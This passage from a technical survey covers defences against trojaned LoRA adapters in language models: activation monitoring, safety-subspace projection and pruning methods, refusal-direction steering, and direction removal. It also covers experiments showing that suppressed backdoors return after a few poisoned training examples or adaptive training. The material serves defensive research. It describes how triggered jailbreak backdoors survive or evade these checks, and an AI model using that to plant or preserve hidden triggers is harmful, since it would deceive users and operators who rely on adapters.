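An attacker can also retry. LoRAScan missed about 5% of triggered jailbreak prompts on OpenChat. If the misses were independent, an attacker who sent 20 different prompts would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. An operator who looked into repeated rejections from one account might stop the attack first, and might be able to identify the trigger from the position of the spikes.

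Neither testing behaviour nor watching activations removes the trojan. If a trojaned adapter passes testing, it goes into use with nothing to stop the trigger from working. An activation monitor lets the operator keep using a suspect adapter, but the protection ends if someone turns the monitor off, merges the adapter or copies the file to another machine.

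## Projecting and pruning an adapter before it is loaded

A user who distrusts an adapter can edit its weights before loading it instead of monitoring every prompt afterwards. Several published methods remove or weaken the parts of an adapter that seem to make a model less safe. In their developers' tests, most of these methods restored many of the refusals a model had lost through fine-tuning. For the five methods described here, those tests didn't include trojans with triggers, so the methods can't yet be recommended against them.

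### Projection on a plane

Projecting an arrow onto a line keeps the part of the arrow that runs along the line and discards the part at right angles to it. If $u$ is the arrow and $v$ is any arrow along the line, the part kept is:

$$\text{proj}(u) = \frac{v\cdot u}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

In an invented example, an adapter's update has only two numbers, and safety training changed the model in the direction $v = (0.4, 0.3)$. For the update $u = (1, 7)$, $v\cdot u$ is 2.5 and $v\cdot v$ is 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives 10, so the projection is $10v$, or (4, 3). The discarded part is $u - 10v$, or (−3, 4).

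The similarity between an update and its projection is the cosine of the angle between them, which here equals the length of the projection divided by the length of the update.

| Update | Part kept | Part discarded | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | (8, 6) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (5, 10) | (8, 6) | (−3, 4) | 0.89 |
| (1, 7) | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 0.71 |
| (−2, 11) | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) | 0.45 |

A method that replaces updates with a similarity below 0.5 would change the last update to (4, 3) and leave the other three unchanged. In a real adapter, each update is a matrix, and the method uses a set of many directions, called the safety subspace, instead of the line.

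### How Safe LoRA chooses what to replace

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced the method that most of the others build on. It needs the adapter and two versions of the model, one with safety training (aligned) and one without (unaligned). It needs no training data. For each matrix that the adapter changes, it takes four steps:

1. It subtracts the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$. For Llama-2, these are the weights of the chat model and of the base model Meta trained it from.
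2. It builds a projector from the difference: $\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.
3. It compares the update with its projection:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert\hat C\Delta W\rVert_F}$$

4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, it replaces $\Delta W$ with $\hat C\Delta W$. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged.

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, like the dot product of two vectors. Hsu and colleagues assume that an update whose direction is far from that of $V$ has probably weakened the model's refusals.

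They also propose a faster projector, $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which takes 0.0086 seconds to build instead of 2.17. The length of its result depends on the size of $V$, so it isn't a true projection. In the plane example, $v$ has length 0.5, so the fast version turns (1, 7) into (2, 1.5), which is half the correct length. If safety training changed a matrix only slightly, the fast version nearly deletes the adapter's update to that matrix.

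The exact formula changes nothing if $V$ is square and invertible, because $\hat C$ is then the identity matrix. It can remove something only if safety training changed the matrix in fewer directions than it has rows. The fast version avoids this problem by giving more weight to the directions that safety training changed most. It also did slightly better in a direct comparison.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on adapters they had trained to summarise dialogues, using 1,000 ordinary examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary. They counted a harmful request as answered if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. All values are percentages.

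| Model | Summary score, no adapter | Untreated adapter | Safe LoRA | Harmful requests answered, no adapter | Untreated adapter | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34 | 50.66 | 49.79 | 3.03 | 45.45 | 8.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.66 | 49.37 | 49.04 | 6.36 | 20.61 | 10.30 |
| Gemma | 32.38 | 49.95 | 46.49 | 2.12 | 93.33 | 32.42 |

The method replaced 7 of the adapter's 64 updates on Llama-2 and about 35% of them on Llama-3. Hsu and colleagues attribute the higher share to weaker safety training in Llama-3. The Gemma adapter lost more skill and still answered about a third of the harmful requests.

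In another test, Llama-2 answered 95.76% of harmful requests after training solely on 100 harmful examples, and Safe LoRA cut this to 3.03%, the same as the original chat model. This result is less informative than it looks because the adapter had no useful skill to protect. The researchers replaced every update in it, and deleting it would have worked as well.

Safe LoRA also helped when the training data contained nothing deliberately harmful. An adapter trained on the Alpaca instructions made Llama-2 answer 86.67% of harmful requests. With Safe LoRA applied to the adapter, that rate fell to 6.67%, and the model's conversational quality rose from 5.06 to 5.62 on a ten-point scale.

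### Dropping whole updates

*Safe Pruning LoRA*, or SPLoRA, by Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), uses the same two models and the exact projector, but deletes suspicious updates instead of replacing them. It measures the distance between each update and its projection, $d = \lVert\Delta W - \hat C\Delta W\rVert_F$, and turns it into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{\text{IQR}(d)}\,\big(d-\bar d\,\big)$$

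Here $\bar d$ is the average distance over the adapter's updates, IQR is the spread of the middle half of the distances, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances. SPLoRA deletes updates that score at or above a threshold, which the researchers set to remove ten updates.

As written, the formula uses the same average and spread for every update in an adapter, so it ranks the updates exactly as the plain distance would. SPLoRA differs from Safe LoRA in taking an update's size into account. In the plane example, (−2, 11) and (−0.2, 1.1) have the same similarity to their projections, but the discarded part is ten times as long for the larger update, so SPLoRA would delete that one first.

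Ao and colleagues used the same mixture of dialogue summaries and harmful examples. They also replaced the updates SPLoRA chose with projections, to separate the effect of which updates are chosen from the effect of what is done to them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Model | Untreated | Safe LoRA | SPLoRA | SPLoRA's choice, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.32 | 8.57 | 6.92 | 6.73 |
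| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.52 | 9.37 | 5.73 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.52 | 9.40 | 8.85 | 9.07 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.46 | 33.56 | 25.64 | 29.65 |

SPLoRA's summary scores were higher than the untreated adapter's on three models and 0.18 points lower on Llama-2. Deleting the chosen updates gave about the same safety as projecting them, except on Gemma. The choice of updates may therefore matter more than whether they are deleted or projected, though most differences between the methods are small. The untreated Llama-2 adapter answered far fewer harmful requests in the SPLoRA experiments than in the *Safe LoRA* experiments (25% compared with 45%), so results from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

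### Adapters without a matching pair of models

Safe LoRA and SPLoRA both need an aligned and an unaligned version of the same model, and users can't always get them. Ao and Rumchurn (2025) point out in *S³LoRA* that the developers of GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B released only base versions. Other models have gone through several rounds of training. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, builds on LLaVA, which builds on LLaMA, so the difference between two LLaMA models doesn't capture the later changes.

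Hsu and colleagues made a substitute for the unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on a few harmful examples, and the results were very close to those with Meta's base model. This helps when the unaligned version is missing, but not when the aligned one is.

S³LoRA avoids the problem by reading only the adapter. It rescales the rows and columns of each update so that a few extreme values don't dominate, approximates the result with a small number of directions, and calculates how concentrated the change is:

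$$\text{sharpness} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_h}$$

It then deletes the ten updates with the highest sharpness. Sharpness is almost the same measure as the energy concentration that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used to look for trojans. Ao and Rumchurn add a step that restores information about the update's overall size, but it multiplies every singular value by the same number, which cancels out of the fraction, so size does not affect the ranking.

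The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat as an agent planner, which breaks a task into steps for tools to carry out. The model answered 2.36% of harmful requests with an untreated planning adapter and 3.65% without one, so there was little lost safety to restore. S³LoRA lowered the rate to 1.23%, and the planning score barely changed, from 69.89 to 69.81. When GPT-3.5 carried out the plans, success on one set of questions rose from 43.36% to 44.52%.

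Those safety tests measured refusals and harmful text but not dangerous tool calls, which are the main concern with a trojaned agent. The method had a larger effect on an Alpaca adapter, reducing the share of harmful requests it answered from 25.31% to 4.75%.

The paper's three task scores for S³LoRA on Gemma (37.82, 44.73 and 87.96) are identical to the scores that *Safe Pruning LoRA* reports for SPLoRA on Llama-3-8B. Two methods tested on different models are very unlikely to get the same three scores, so at least one table probably contains the wrong figures.

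### Weakening updates instead of deleting them

Projection can remove part of the adapter's skill as well as what made it unsafe. *CSULoRA*, by Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), is meant to limit this loss by shrinking suspicious parts of an update. It needs the same two models as Safe LoRA, but keeps only enough of the strongest directions in $V$ to account for 95% of $V$'s squared size. Dropping the weaker directions also avoids a projector that changes nothing.

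A weight matrix has input directions and output directions, so CSULoRA builds a projector for each, $P_R$ for inputs and $P_L$ for outputs. Together they split the update into four blocks:

| Block | Inputs in the safety subspace | Outputs in the safety subspace |
|---|---|---|
| $P_L\,\Delta W\,P_R$ | Yes | Yes |
| $P_L\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$ | No | Yes |
| $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,P_R$ | Yes | No |
| $(I-P_L)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_R)$ | No | No |

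The first block stays as it is. For each of the others, CSULoRA looks for a new block $X_b$ that is close to the original $\Delta W_b$ but not too large, by minimising:

$$\tfrac12\lVert X_b-\Delta W_b\rVert_F^2+\tfrac12\lambda_b\lVert X_b\rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $X_b - \Delta W_b + \lambda_b X_b = 0$, so:

$$X_b = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_b}\,\Delta W_b,\qquad \lambda_b=\frac{E_b}{E_{\text{first}}+0.05\,E_{\text{total}}}$$

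$E$ is the squared Frobenius norm of a block, of the first block or of all four together. A block shrinks more if it is large compared with the first one. These invented values put everything outside the first block into a single other block:

| First block ($E$) | Other block ($E$) | Penalty ($\lambda$) | Share of the other block kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.91 | 52% |
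| 0 | 100 | 20 | 4.8% |

The last step finds the closest update with the adapter's original rank, so the treated file has the same format as before.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The table gives the models' scores for following instructions and the share of harmful requests they answered, both in percent.

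| Adapter | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | Harmful requests | Gemma-3-4B, instructions | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
| Untreated | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| SPLoRA | 81.21 | 52.31 | 86.77 | 50.19 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

CSULoRA was the only one of the three methods that worked on both models. On Llama it kept 60% of the skill the adapter had added, and on Gemma the treated adapter scored slightly better than the untreated one. However, the researchers ran the older methods with default settings, and these methods might have done better with thresholds chosen for these models. Safe LoRA was useless on Llama but good on Gemma, which suggests that a user can't rely on the default.

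### Learning the correction from pairs of adapters

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single safety subspace suits every adapter. Its method, NeWTral, learns how to correct adapters from pairs of examples. The researchers trained these pairs for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, with one adapter trained only on data from the field and the other with safety examples added. Neural networks then learned to turn the first adapter's weights into weights similar to the second's.

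One network makes small corrections that preserve the adapter's skill, and another makes large corrections that often damage it. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics for each thin matrix and chooses a number $g$ between 0 and 1 to blend the two results:

$$W_{\text{treated}} = (1-g)\,W_{\text{small}} + g\,W_{\text{large}}$$

The user needs only the adapter and the trained networks, but someone first has to train a set of networks for each base model.

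Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, NeWTral cut the share of harmful requests that the models answered from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 3.7 percentage points on average. Arazzi and colleagues also compared NeWTral with the earlier methods. The last column of this table measures how closely answers to ordinary questions matched the untreated adapter's.

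| Method | Harmful requests answered before | After | Relative reduction | Match with untreated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 71.39% | 53.71% | 24.8% | 65.59% |
| SPLoRA | 54.14% | 46.78% | 13.6% | 73.18% |
| CSULoRA | 54.14% | 43.63% | 19.4% | 68.02% |
| NeWTral | 71.39% | 10.46% | 85.4% | 87.35% |

SPLoRA and CSULoRA started from a lower rate because they ran on instruction-tuned models, which both methods require. NeWTral ran on base models that did not refuse requests to begin with. Most people attach adapters to chat models, and using NeWTral on those would require training new networks on adapters made for them.

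To explain the older methods' poor results, Arazzi and colleagues compared the change from unsafe to safe weights in different fields. The average cosine between these changes was 0.028, so the correction for a medical adapter was nearly perpendicular to the one for a legal adapter. This is evidence against a single fixed correction, but part of each change may be random variation between two training runs. Training the same adapter twice with different random seeds would measure that variation.

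CSULoRA's rate of 43.63% is also far above the 1–2% in its developers' tests. One possible reason is that the adapters in those tests became unsafe through training on 1,000 unsafe examples, while the adapters here were trained only on ordinary data from their field.

Arazzi and colleagues also treated 14 adapters from Hugging Face, including five that their publishers had made to remove refusals. The share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9% overall. Twelve adapters improved and two became slightly worse. The researchers don't claim the treatment protects against a publisher who has the networks and trains an adapter to defeat them. When they tested this, the treated adapter still answered 85% of harmful questions.

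### Whether these methods remove a trojan

| Method | What the user needs besides the adapter | What made the tested adapters unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Aligned and unaligned models | Harmful examples or ordinary fine-tuning |
| SPLoRA | Aligned and unaligned models | Harmful examples or ordinary fine-tuning |
| S³LoRA | Nothing | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| CSULoRA | Aligned and unaligned models | Unsafe examples |
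| NeWTral | Trained networks for the base model | Training without safety examples, or deliberate removal of refusals |

None of these tests included a hidden behaviour that depends on a trigger. The papers report an "attack success rate", but this usually means the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the model answers. A model with a jailbreak backdoor can have a low rate even before its adapter is projected or pruned, so a low rate afterwards is not evidence that the backdoor is gone.

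Research on triggered trojans hasn't filled this gap. Huo and colleagues tested their own defence on five kinds of jailbreak backdoor, but compared it with further training, pruning and a regularisation method, not with any of the five methods here. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) tested another kind of projection on triggered trojans, which targets the trigger's direction instead of a safety subspace.

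The safety methods are most likely to work against a trojan that switches off refusals, since its weights might oppose the changes that safety training made. They are less likely to work against one that promotes a product. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and recommending one brand of painkiller over another isn't dangerous in that sense. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models may therefore not include this behaviour, in which case the trojan lies outside the safety subspace.

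Projection would still delete such a trojan from any update it replaced, but it could also delete the adapter's advertised skill, which may lie outside the subspace too. Suppose an update has three numbers, for safety, medical skill and product promotion. A clean adapter has the update (3, 4, 0) and a trojaned one has (3, 4, 1). Their similarities to the safety direction are 0.60 and 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, neither update changes, so the trojan remains. With a threshold of 0.7, both become (3, 0, 0), which removes the medical skill as well as the trojan.

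CSULoRA has a milder form of the same problem. If most of an update lies inside the safety subspace and a small trojan lies outside it, the trojan keeps nearly all its strength, as in the first row of the table of invented penalties.

Promotion could lie partly inside the subspace, where these methods would preserve it. The difference between a base and a chat model includes everything the chat model learned, such as how to phrase a recommendation. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their subspace is only a proxy for safety and may contain unrelated changes.

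Except for NeWTral's, the experiments also used adapters that changed only attention matrices, but removal tests on trojaned adapters found most of the hidden behaviour in feed-forward matrices. A user could apply the same formulas to those matrices, but would have to choose new thresholds without published results as a guide.

### How much to remove

Every threshold trades off safety against task performance. Ao and colleagues varied the number of updates that SPLoRA deleted from the dialogue-summary adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first and last rows come from their main results, and the fourth column is calculated from the summary scores.

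| Updates deleted | Threshold | Summary score | Added skill kept | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.04 | 100% | 25.32% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 29.76 | 86% | 7.93% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 30.86 | 98% | 6.92% |
| 15 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 76% | 7.56% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 28.48 | 72% | 8.62% |
| All (no adapter) | – | 21.85 | 0% | 5.22% |

Most of the safety gain came from the first five deletions. Deleting 20 updates instead of 10 removed about a quarter of the added skill and did not improve safety further. The small rise in harmful answers after ten deletions may be chance, since removing the whole adapter must bring the rate back down to 5.22%. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.88 quadrupled the number of deletions, so using a fixed threshold copied from another adapter could easily delete too many or too few updates.

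Ao and colleagues chose ten deletions because that setting gave the best results. Someone with a suspect adapter could likewise measure its skill and its answers to plain harmful requests at each setting, but they couldn't measure how often a trojan still works without knowing the trigger.

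## Removing the trigger itself, and whether it returns

A defender can stop an adapter from responding to its trigger without removing all of the trojan from the weights. Fu and Gao removed one direction from each matrix of a trojaned adapter, which cut attack success to 0%. They then trained the model on five poisoned examples, and the trojan fully returned after one pass. A model without a trojan learned the same behaviour in two passes, so the remnants saved the attacker only one pass.

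### Suppression and erasure

A defence suppresses a trojan if the trigger stops working, and erases it if the weights that produced the hidden behaviour are gone too. Attack success is near zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Suppose the attacker's output appears when the output's score passes 5, and the trojan gives it a score of 8. A defence that lowers the score to 4 makes the trigger fail, but a little training that adds 2 points brings the behaviour back. The same training would raise the score in a clean model only from 0 to 2.

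Researchers can measure this difference by training the treated model on a few poisoned examples. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) introduced one such test, called a retuning attack. Researchers also need to train a clean model on the same examples, because almost any model will learn the behaviour eventually. If the treated model learns it faster than the clean one, part of the trojan probably remained.

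### Retraining on clean data

The obvious way to remove a trojan is to train the adapter further on clean examples. Dong and colleagues did this with three of their adapters for up to 3,750 steps, twice the default training length. Attack success stayed high, and the FUSION adapter was the most resistant. They picked these adapters for their high attack success, so weaker trojans might have faded more.

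Huo and colleagues got a similar result with jailbreak backdoors in adapters for grade-school maths. Training on 300 clean maths examples changed average attack success by less than two percentage points on each of three models.

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that LoRA updates fail to cancel the model's response to a trigger because they are too weak compared with the pretrained weights and point in the wrong directions. However, they studied attempts to repair a poisoned base model with a clean adapter. Further training a trojaned adapter changes the same matrices that hold the trojan, so the size of the update may matter less, but the lack of triggers in the clean data is still a problem.

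Clean training sometimes does more. In the LoRAScan tests, it made the jailbreak backdoors on DeepSeek far less effective. Fu and Gao report 0% attack success after "clean retraining" on 100 to 1,000 examples, which took 69 to 531 seconds.

That result probably doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because Fu and Gao seem to have trained new adapters instead of repairing the trojaned one. After retraining on 50 clean examples, the model's loss on poisoned examples was 2.265, almost the same as the 2.270 for the base model alone. Retraining a trojaned adapter on so few examples would be unlikely to remove the trojan so completely, but a new adapter trained on clean data would never have contained it. A user with enough data to train a new adapter has no need for one from a stranger.

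### Steering the model towards refusal

LoRA-Patch, the defence proposed by Huo and colleagues, leaves all the weights unchanged and corrects the model's internal state as it runs. It relies on the refusal direction, the typical difference between how a model represents harmful and harmless requests. If $h_l(x)$ is the list of numbers the model carries forward after layer $l$, the refusal direction at that layer is:

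$$r_l = \text{average of } h_l(x) \text{ over harmful } x \;-\; \text{average of } h_l(x) \text{ over harmless } x$$

The defender calculates this direction for the base model alone and again with the suspect adapter attached. The cosine between the two directions measures how far the adapter has moved the model's refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a clean maths adapter caused moderate drift, and adapters with five different jailbreak backdoors caused much more. The experiment included only one clean adapter, so it can't show how often clean adapters drift as far as the backdoored ones.

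To correct the drift, LoRA-Patch adds a fixed push to the model's state at each of the last eight layers:

$$\hat h_l = h_l + 1.1\,b_l + 0.6\,\hat o_l$$

Here $b_l$ is the base model's refusal direction, and $\hat o_l$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to $b_l$. Both are scaled to length one. If the base direction is (1, 0) and the adapted one is (0.6, 0.8), then $\hat o_l$ is (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). Most of this vector lies along the trusted base model's direction, with a smaller adjustment for the adapter.

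The next table gives averages over the five backdoors, in percent. The researchers trained separate adapters for maths and for commonsense questions.

| Model and task | Attack success before | After | Task accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 76.8 | 39.0 | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.7 | 40.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 78.2 | 50.1 | 59.7 | 57.4 |
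| Llama-3-8B, commonsense | 73.5 | 42.0 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | 75.4 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense | 78.6 | 71.1 | 80.2 | 79.9 |

LoRA-Patch did better than further training, pruning and a regularisation method, but the trigger still worked at least 39% of the time on average, so an attacker who failed once could try again. The defence also did little to weaken the trigger in the Mistral commonsense adapters.

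The default setup, which used maths questions as the harmless examples for the Llama-3 maths adapters, may not be the best one. Replacing those questions with general instructions from Alpaca lowered average attack success from 39% to about 23% and slightly improved accuracy. A user may therefore not need any data from the adapter's own task.

Stronger steering reduced one backdoor's attack success rate further, to 10%, but cut maths accuracy by about five points. The choice of layers mattered even more. Steering every layer gave an attack success rate of 100% and a maths score of zero. A model that scores zero in maths has probably stopped writing sensible text, so the scoring seems to count nonsense as a successful attack. Nonsense outputs may therefore also account for some of the remaining attack success in the table.

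The patch took about 15 seconds to build for Llama-3-8B and lowered clean adapters' maths accuracy by less than two points. But it is designed only to suppress the trojan, which stays in the adapter file. When Huo and colleagues trained backdoors with the defence in mind, the patch lowered average attack success only from 79% to 62%.

### Trojans that leave refusals alone

Refusal drift probably wouldn't reveal a trojan that recommends a brand or inserts a link. The change in the refusal direction is the adapter's average effect on harmful requests minus its average effect on harmless ones. Without the trigger, such a trojan has little effect on either group, and any slight effect should be similar on both, so the subtraction cancels most of it.

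A jailbreak backdoor differs from other trojans because it is trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. That training can change how the model represents harmful requests even when the trigger is absent. All five backdoors in the LoRA-Patch tests were of this kind, so the tests provide no evidence about other trojans.

The correction has the same limitation, because pushing a model towards refusal doesn't stop it from naming the wrong painkiller when it answers an ordinary question.

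Drift isn't proof of a trojan either. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and an openly uncensored adapter would presumably drift a long way. A large drift is a good reason to test an adapter on harmful requests, but a small drift is only weak evidence that it's safe to use.

### Removing the direction an adapter responds in most

Fu and Gao edit the adapter itself. Unlike the safety-subspace methods, theirs finds the direction to remove by running prompts through the model. It needs the adapter, the base model and 12 ordinary instructions:

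1. The defender runs the 12 instructions, then runs each again with six different phrases added at the end, which makes 72 altered prompts.
2. For each adapted matrix, the software measures how much each added phrase changes the adapter's output.
3. It subtracts the average change from the 72 changes and finds the direction $u$ in which they vary most.
4. It removes that direction from the matrix $B$ and leaves $A$ alone:

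$$B' = (I - uu^\top)B$$

In an invented example, $B$ has two columns. The first, (3, 4), produces the trojan's output, and the second, (1, 0), produces the adapter's skill. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8), removing each column's component along $u$ turns the first into (0, 0) and the second into (0.64, −0.48). This removes the trojan, but it also shortens the skill column to 80% of its original length and changes its direction.

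The added phrases don't have to include the trigger. Polite endings such as "thank you" worked as well as the real triggers in a test on one adapter with three triggers. They work because $B$ stretches some directions more than others, so almost any change in the input produces an output change close to $B$'s strongest direction. If the trojan dominates the adapter, that direction carries most of the trojan.

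The method removes the strongest direction from any adapter, including a clean one, so it doesn't really identify a trojan. Fu and Gao tried it on a clean adapter that shortened the average reply from the base model's 141 characters to 56. After the treatment, the average was 119, so the method had undone about three-quarters of the shortening.

### How well the removal worked

The researchers tested six models, one at two levels of precision. The trojans made the models recommend a malicious command. Each test used 240 prompts, pairing each of 12 instructions with each of 20 endings. One ending was the exact trigger, and the others were similar or unrelated phrases. All values are percentages.

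| Model | Exact trigger, before | All 20 endings, before | All 20 endings, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100 | 60.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (16-bit) | 50 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (4-bit) | 100 | 34.2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (4-bit) | 100 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (4-bit) | 100 | 12.9 | 0 |
| InternLM2.5-1.8B (4-bit) | 100 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Spark-X2.6-4B (4-bit) | 100 | 17.5 | 16.2 |

The low starting rates for some models may reflect how few prompts contain the exact trigger. It appears in 12 of the 240, or 5%, so a trojan that responds to almost nothing else would score about 5%.

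In a further test on the smallest model, using 50 new instructions, the treatment lowered attack success from 70.3% to zero in 1,000 prompts. Treating that model took a total of 4.8 seconds on a laptop graphics card, including 3.8 seconds to run the prompts. Larger models would take longer.

The method failed on Spark because the trojan was spread over all eight directions of the adapter. The exact trigger still worked every time after treatment, and Fu and Gao could stop it only by shrinking the whole update to 30% of its strength. On the smallest Qwen model, a trigger based on sentence structure also still worked 54.2% of the time after one direction was removed. Removing six directions from both $A$ and $B$ reduced that rate to 0%.

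The evidence that adapters keep their skill is mixed. On 300 multiple-choice questions, the treated adapter scored 38.3%, compared with 38.7% for the base model alone. This rules out serious damage to general ability, but deleting the adapter would have given nearly the same score. A better test used an adapter trained to write answers in a fixed format. It followed the format 100% of the time before treatment and 86% afterwards. With the adapter switched off, the model never followed it.

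### What five poisoned examples bring back

To test for erasure, Fu and Gao merged each treated adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five examples that contained the trigger and the attacker's response. The further training was therefore a fresh attack and not the ordinary fine-tuning a user might do. These are the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Starting model | Attack success after one pass | After two passes | Loss in the first pass |
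|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never poisoned | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Trojaned adapter, one direction removed from $B$ | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Trojaned adapter, six directions removed from $A$ and $B$ | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Same, with parts of a clean adapter added | 0% | 25% | 2.646 |
| Clean adapter, 100 examples | 0% | 66.7% | 2.408 |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

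All the starting models reached 100% after three passes. Each percentage comes from 12 prompts, so one prompt changes it by 8.3 points. With 50 prompts and three training runs, the 25% figure rose to 43.3%, about the same as for the clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples.

The first two rows are good evidence that removing one direction had not erased the trojan. The treated model's loss was less than a fifth of the base model's, so it started much closer to the attacker's response. But the clean base model caught up after another pass over the same five examples, so an attacker who can train a model on poisoned data can trojan a clean model almost as easily as a treated one.

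A second experiment strengthens the case for remnants. The researchers removed more and more directions from both $A$ and $B$ and repeated the training each time.

| Directions removed | Share of $B$ removed | Response to added phrases that remained | Attack success after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 58% | 100% |
| 2 | 31% | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 28% | 75% |
| 4 | 49% | 23% | 41.7% |
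| 5 | 58% | 17% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 67% | 12% | 0% |

When less of the adapter's response remained, the trojan returned less readily. Scrambling the trojaned adapter's directions without changing its size also removed the head start, so the return depended on what the remaining weights did rather than their size. But preventing a return after one pass required discarding two-thirds of $B$, and the second pass restored the trojan anyway.

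The trojan also returned quickly on larger models. With one direction removed, it returned in one pass on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models. On InternLM, it returned in one pass even with six directions removed, so removing six doesn't reliably prevent a fast return.

Fu and Gao report that other defences failed in the same way, but they tested altered versions of two of them, so those results are weak evidence of how the original methods would perform. Their "LoRA-Patch" edits the adapter's weights, whereas the original leaves them unchanged. They also altered the method from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes a trojan's direction from a whole model while protecting the model's refusal directions. Their version protected the adapter's main clean direction instead, and the trigger still worked 58% of the time before any further training.

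### Who is harmed if a trojan returns

Reactivation in these tests requires someone to train the treated model on examples with the trigger. A person who treats an adapter and loads it without training it further isn't exposed to this. Their main risk is that the treatment failed, as it did on Spark.

A company that keeps training the model on outside data, such as customer conversations or web pages, is more exposed, because an attacker who knows the trigger could add a few poisoned examples to that data. Someone who removes the trigger from an adapter and republishes the adapter as clean passes the same risk to everyone who trains it further. But training on unchecked data is dangerous even with a clean model, so a company that does this would gain more from checking the data than from removing the trigger more thoroughly.

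The experiments don't show whether ordinary clean training could bring back a suppressed trojan, which would be much more worrying because it could happen to an honest user by accident. Fu and Gao also tested only retraining, while *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes attacks that revive leftover backdoors through queries alone. If such attacks work on treated LoRA adapters, people who never retrain would be at risk too.

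### A defence in four stages

Fu and Gao recommend combining several defences:

1. Screen the adapter with behavioural tests and a check of its internal activity, such as LoRAScan.
2. Remove the suspicious directions from its weights.
3. Filter the model's output while it runs.
4. Repeat the reactivation test from time to time.

The first stage is necessary because the second damages clean adapters. It is also the harder of the two, since it has to detect a trojan when the trigger is unknown. A trojaned adapter that passes the first stage would skip the second and go into use with its trojan intact. The second stage is mainly useful for adapters that are hard to replace.

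The output filter caught 144 of 145 malicious commands and flagged no clean answers. The total matches the 60.4% of 240 prompts that activated the untreated trojan. An appendix lists only 144 commands, all caught, so it probably leaves out the one that got through. All these outputs contained the same basic command, so this test has the same weakness as the test of tool-call inspection by Pallakonda and colleagues.

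The researchers then rewrote the command several ways, giving six versions in total. A filter for known addresses caught four of them, and a filter for dangerous command structures caught all six. Neither kind of filter can detect a misleading medical answer or a persuasive sales message.

The fourth stage, the reactivation test, is difficult for users who downloaded the adapter, although they need it most. It requires poisoned examples with the real trigger, which they don't have. A test with an invented trigger would mostly measure how quickly the model learns something new. Repeating the reactivation test also makes little sense unless someone has changed the weights since the last one.

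Fu and Gao tested parts of this pipeline separately but don't report testing all four stages together. The filter's 99.3% and the removal's 0% therefore don't give an overall success rate, especially since both figures come from trojans that recommend one kind of command on a very small model.
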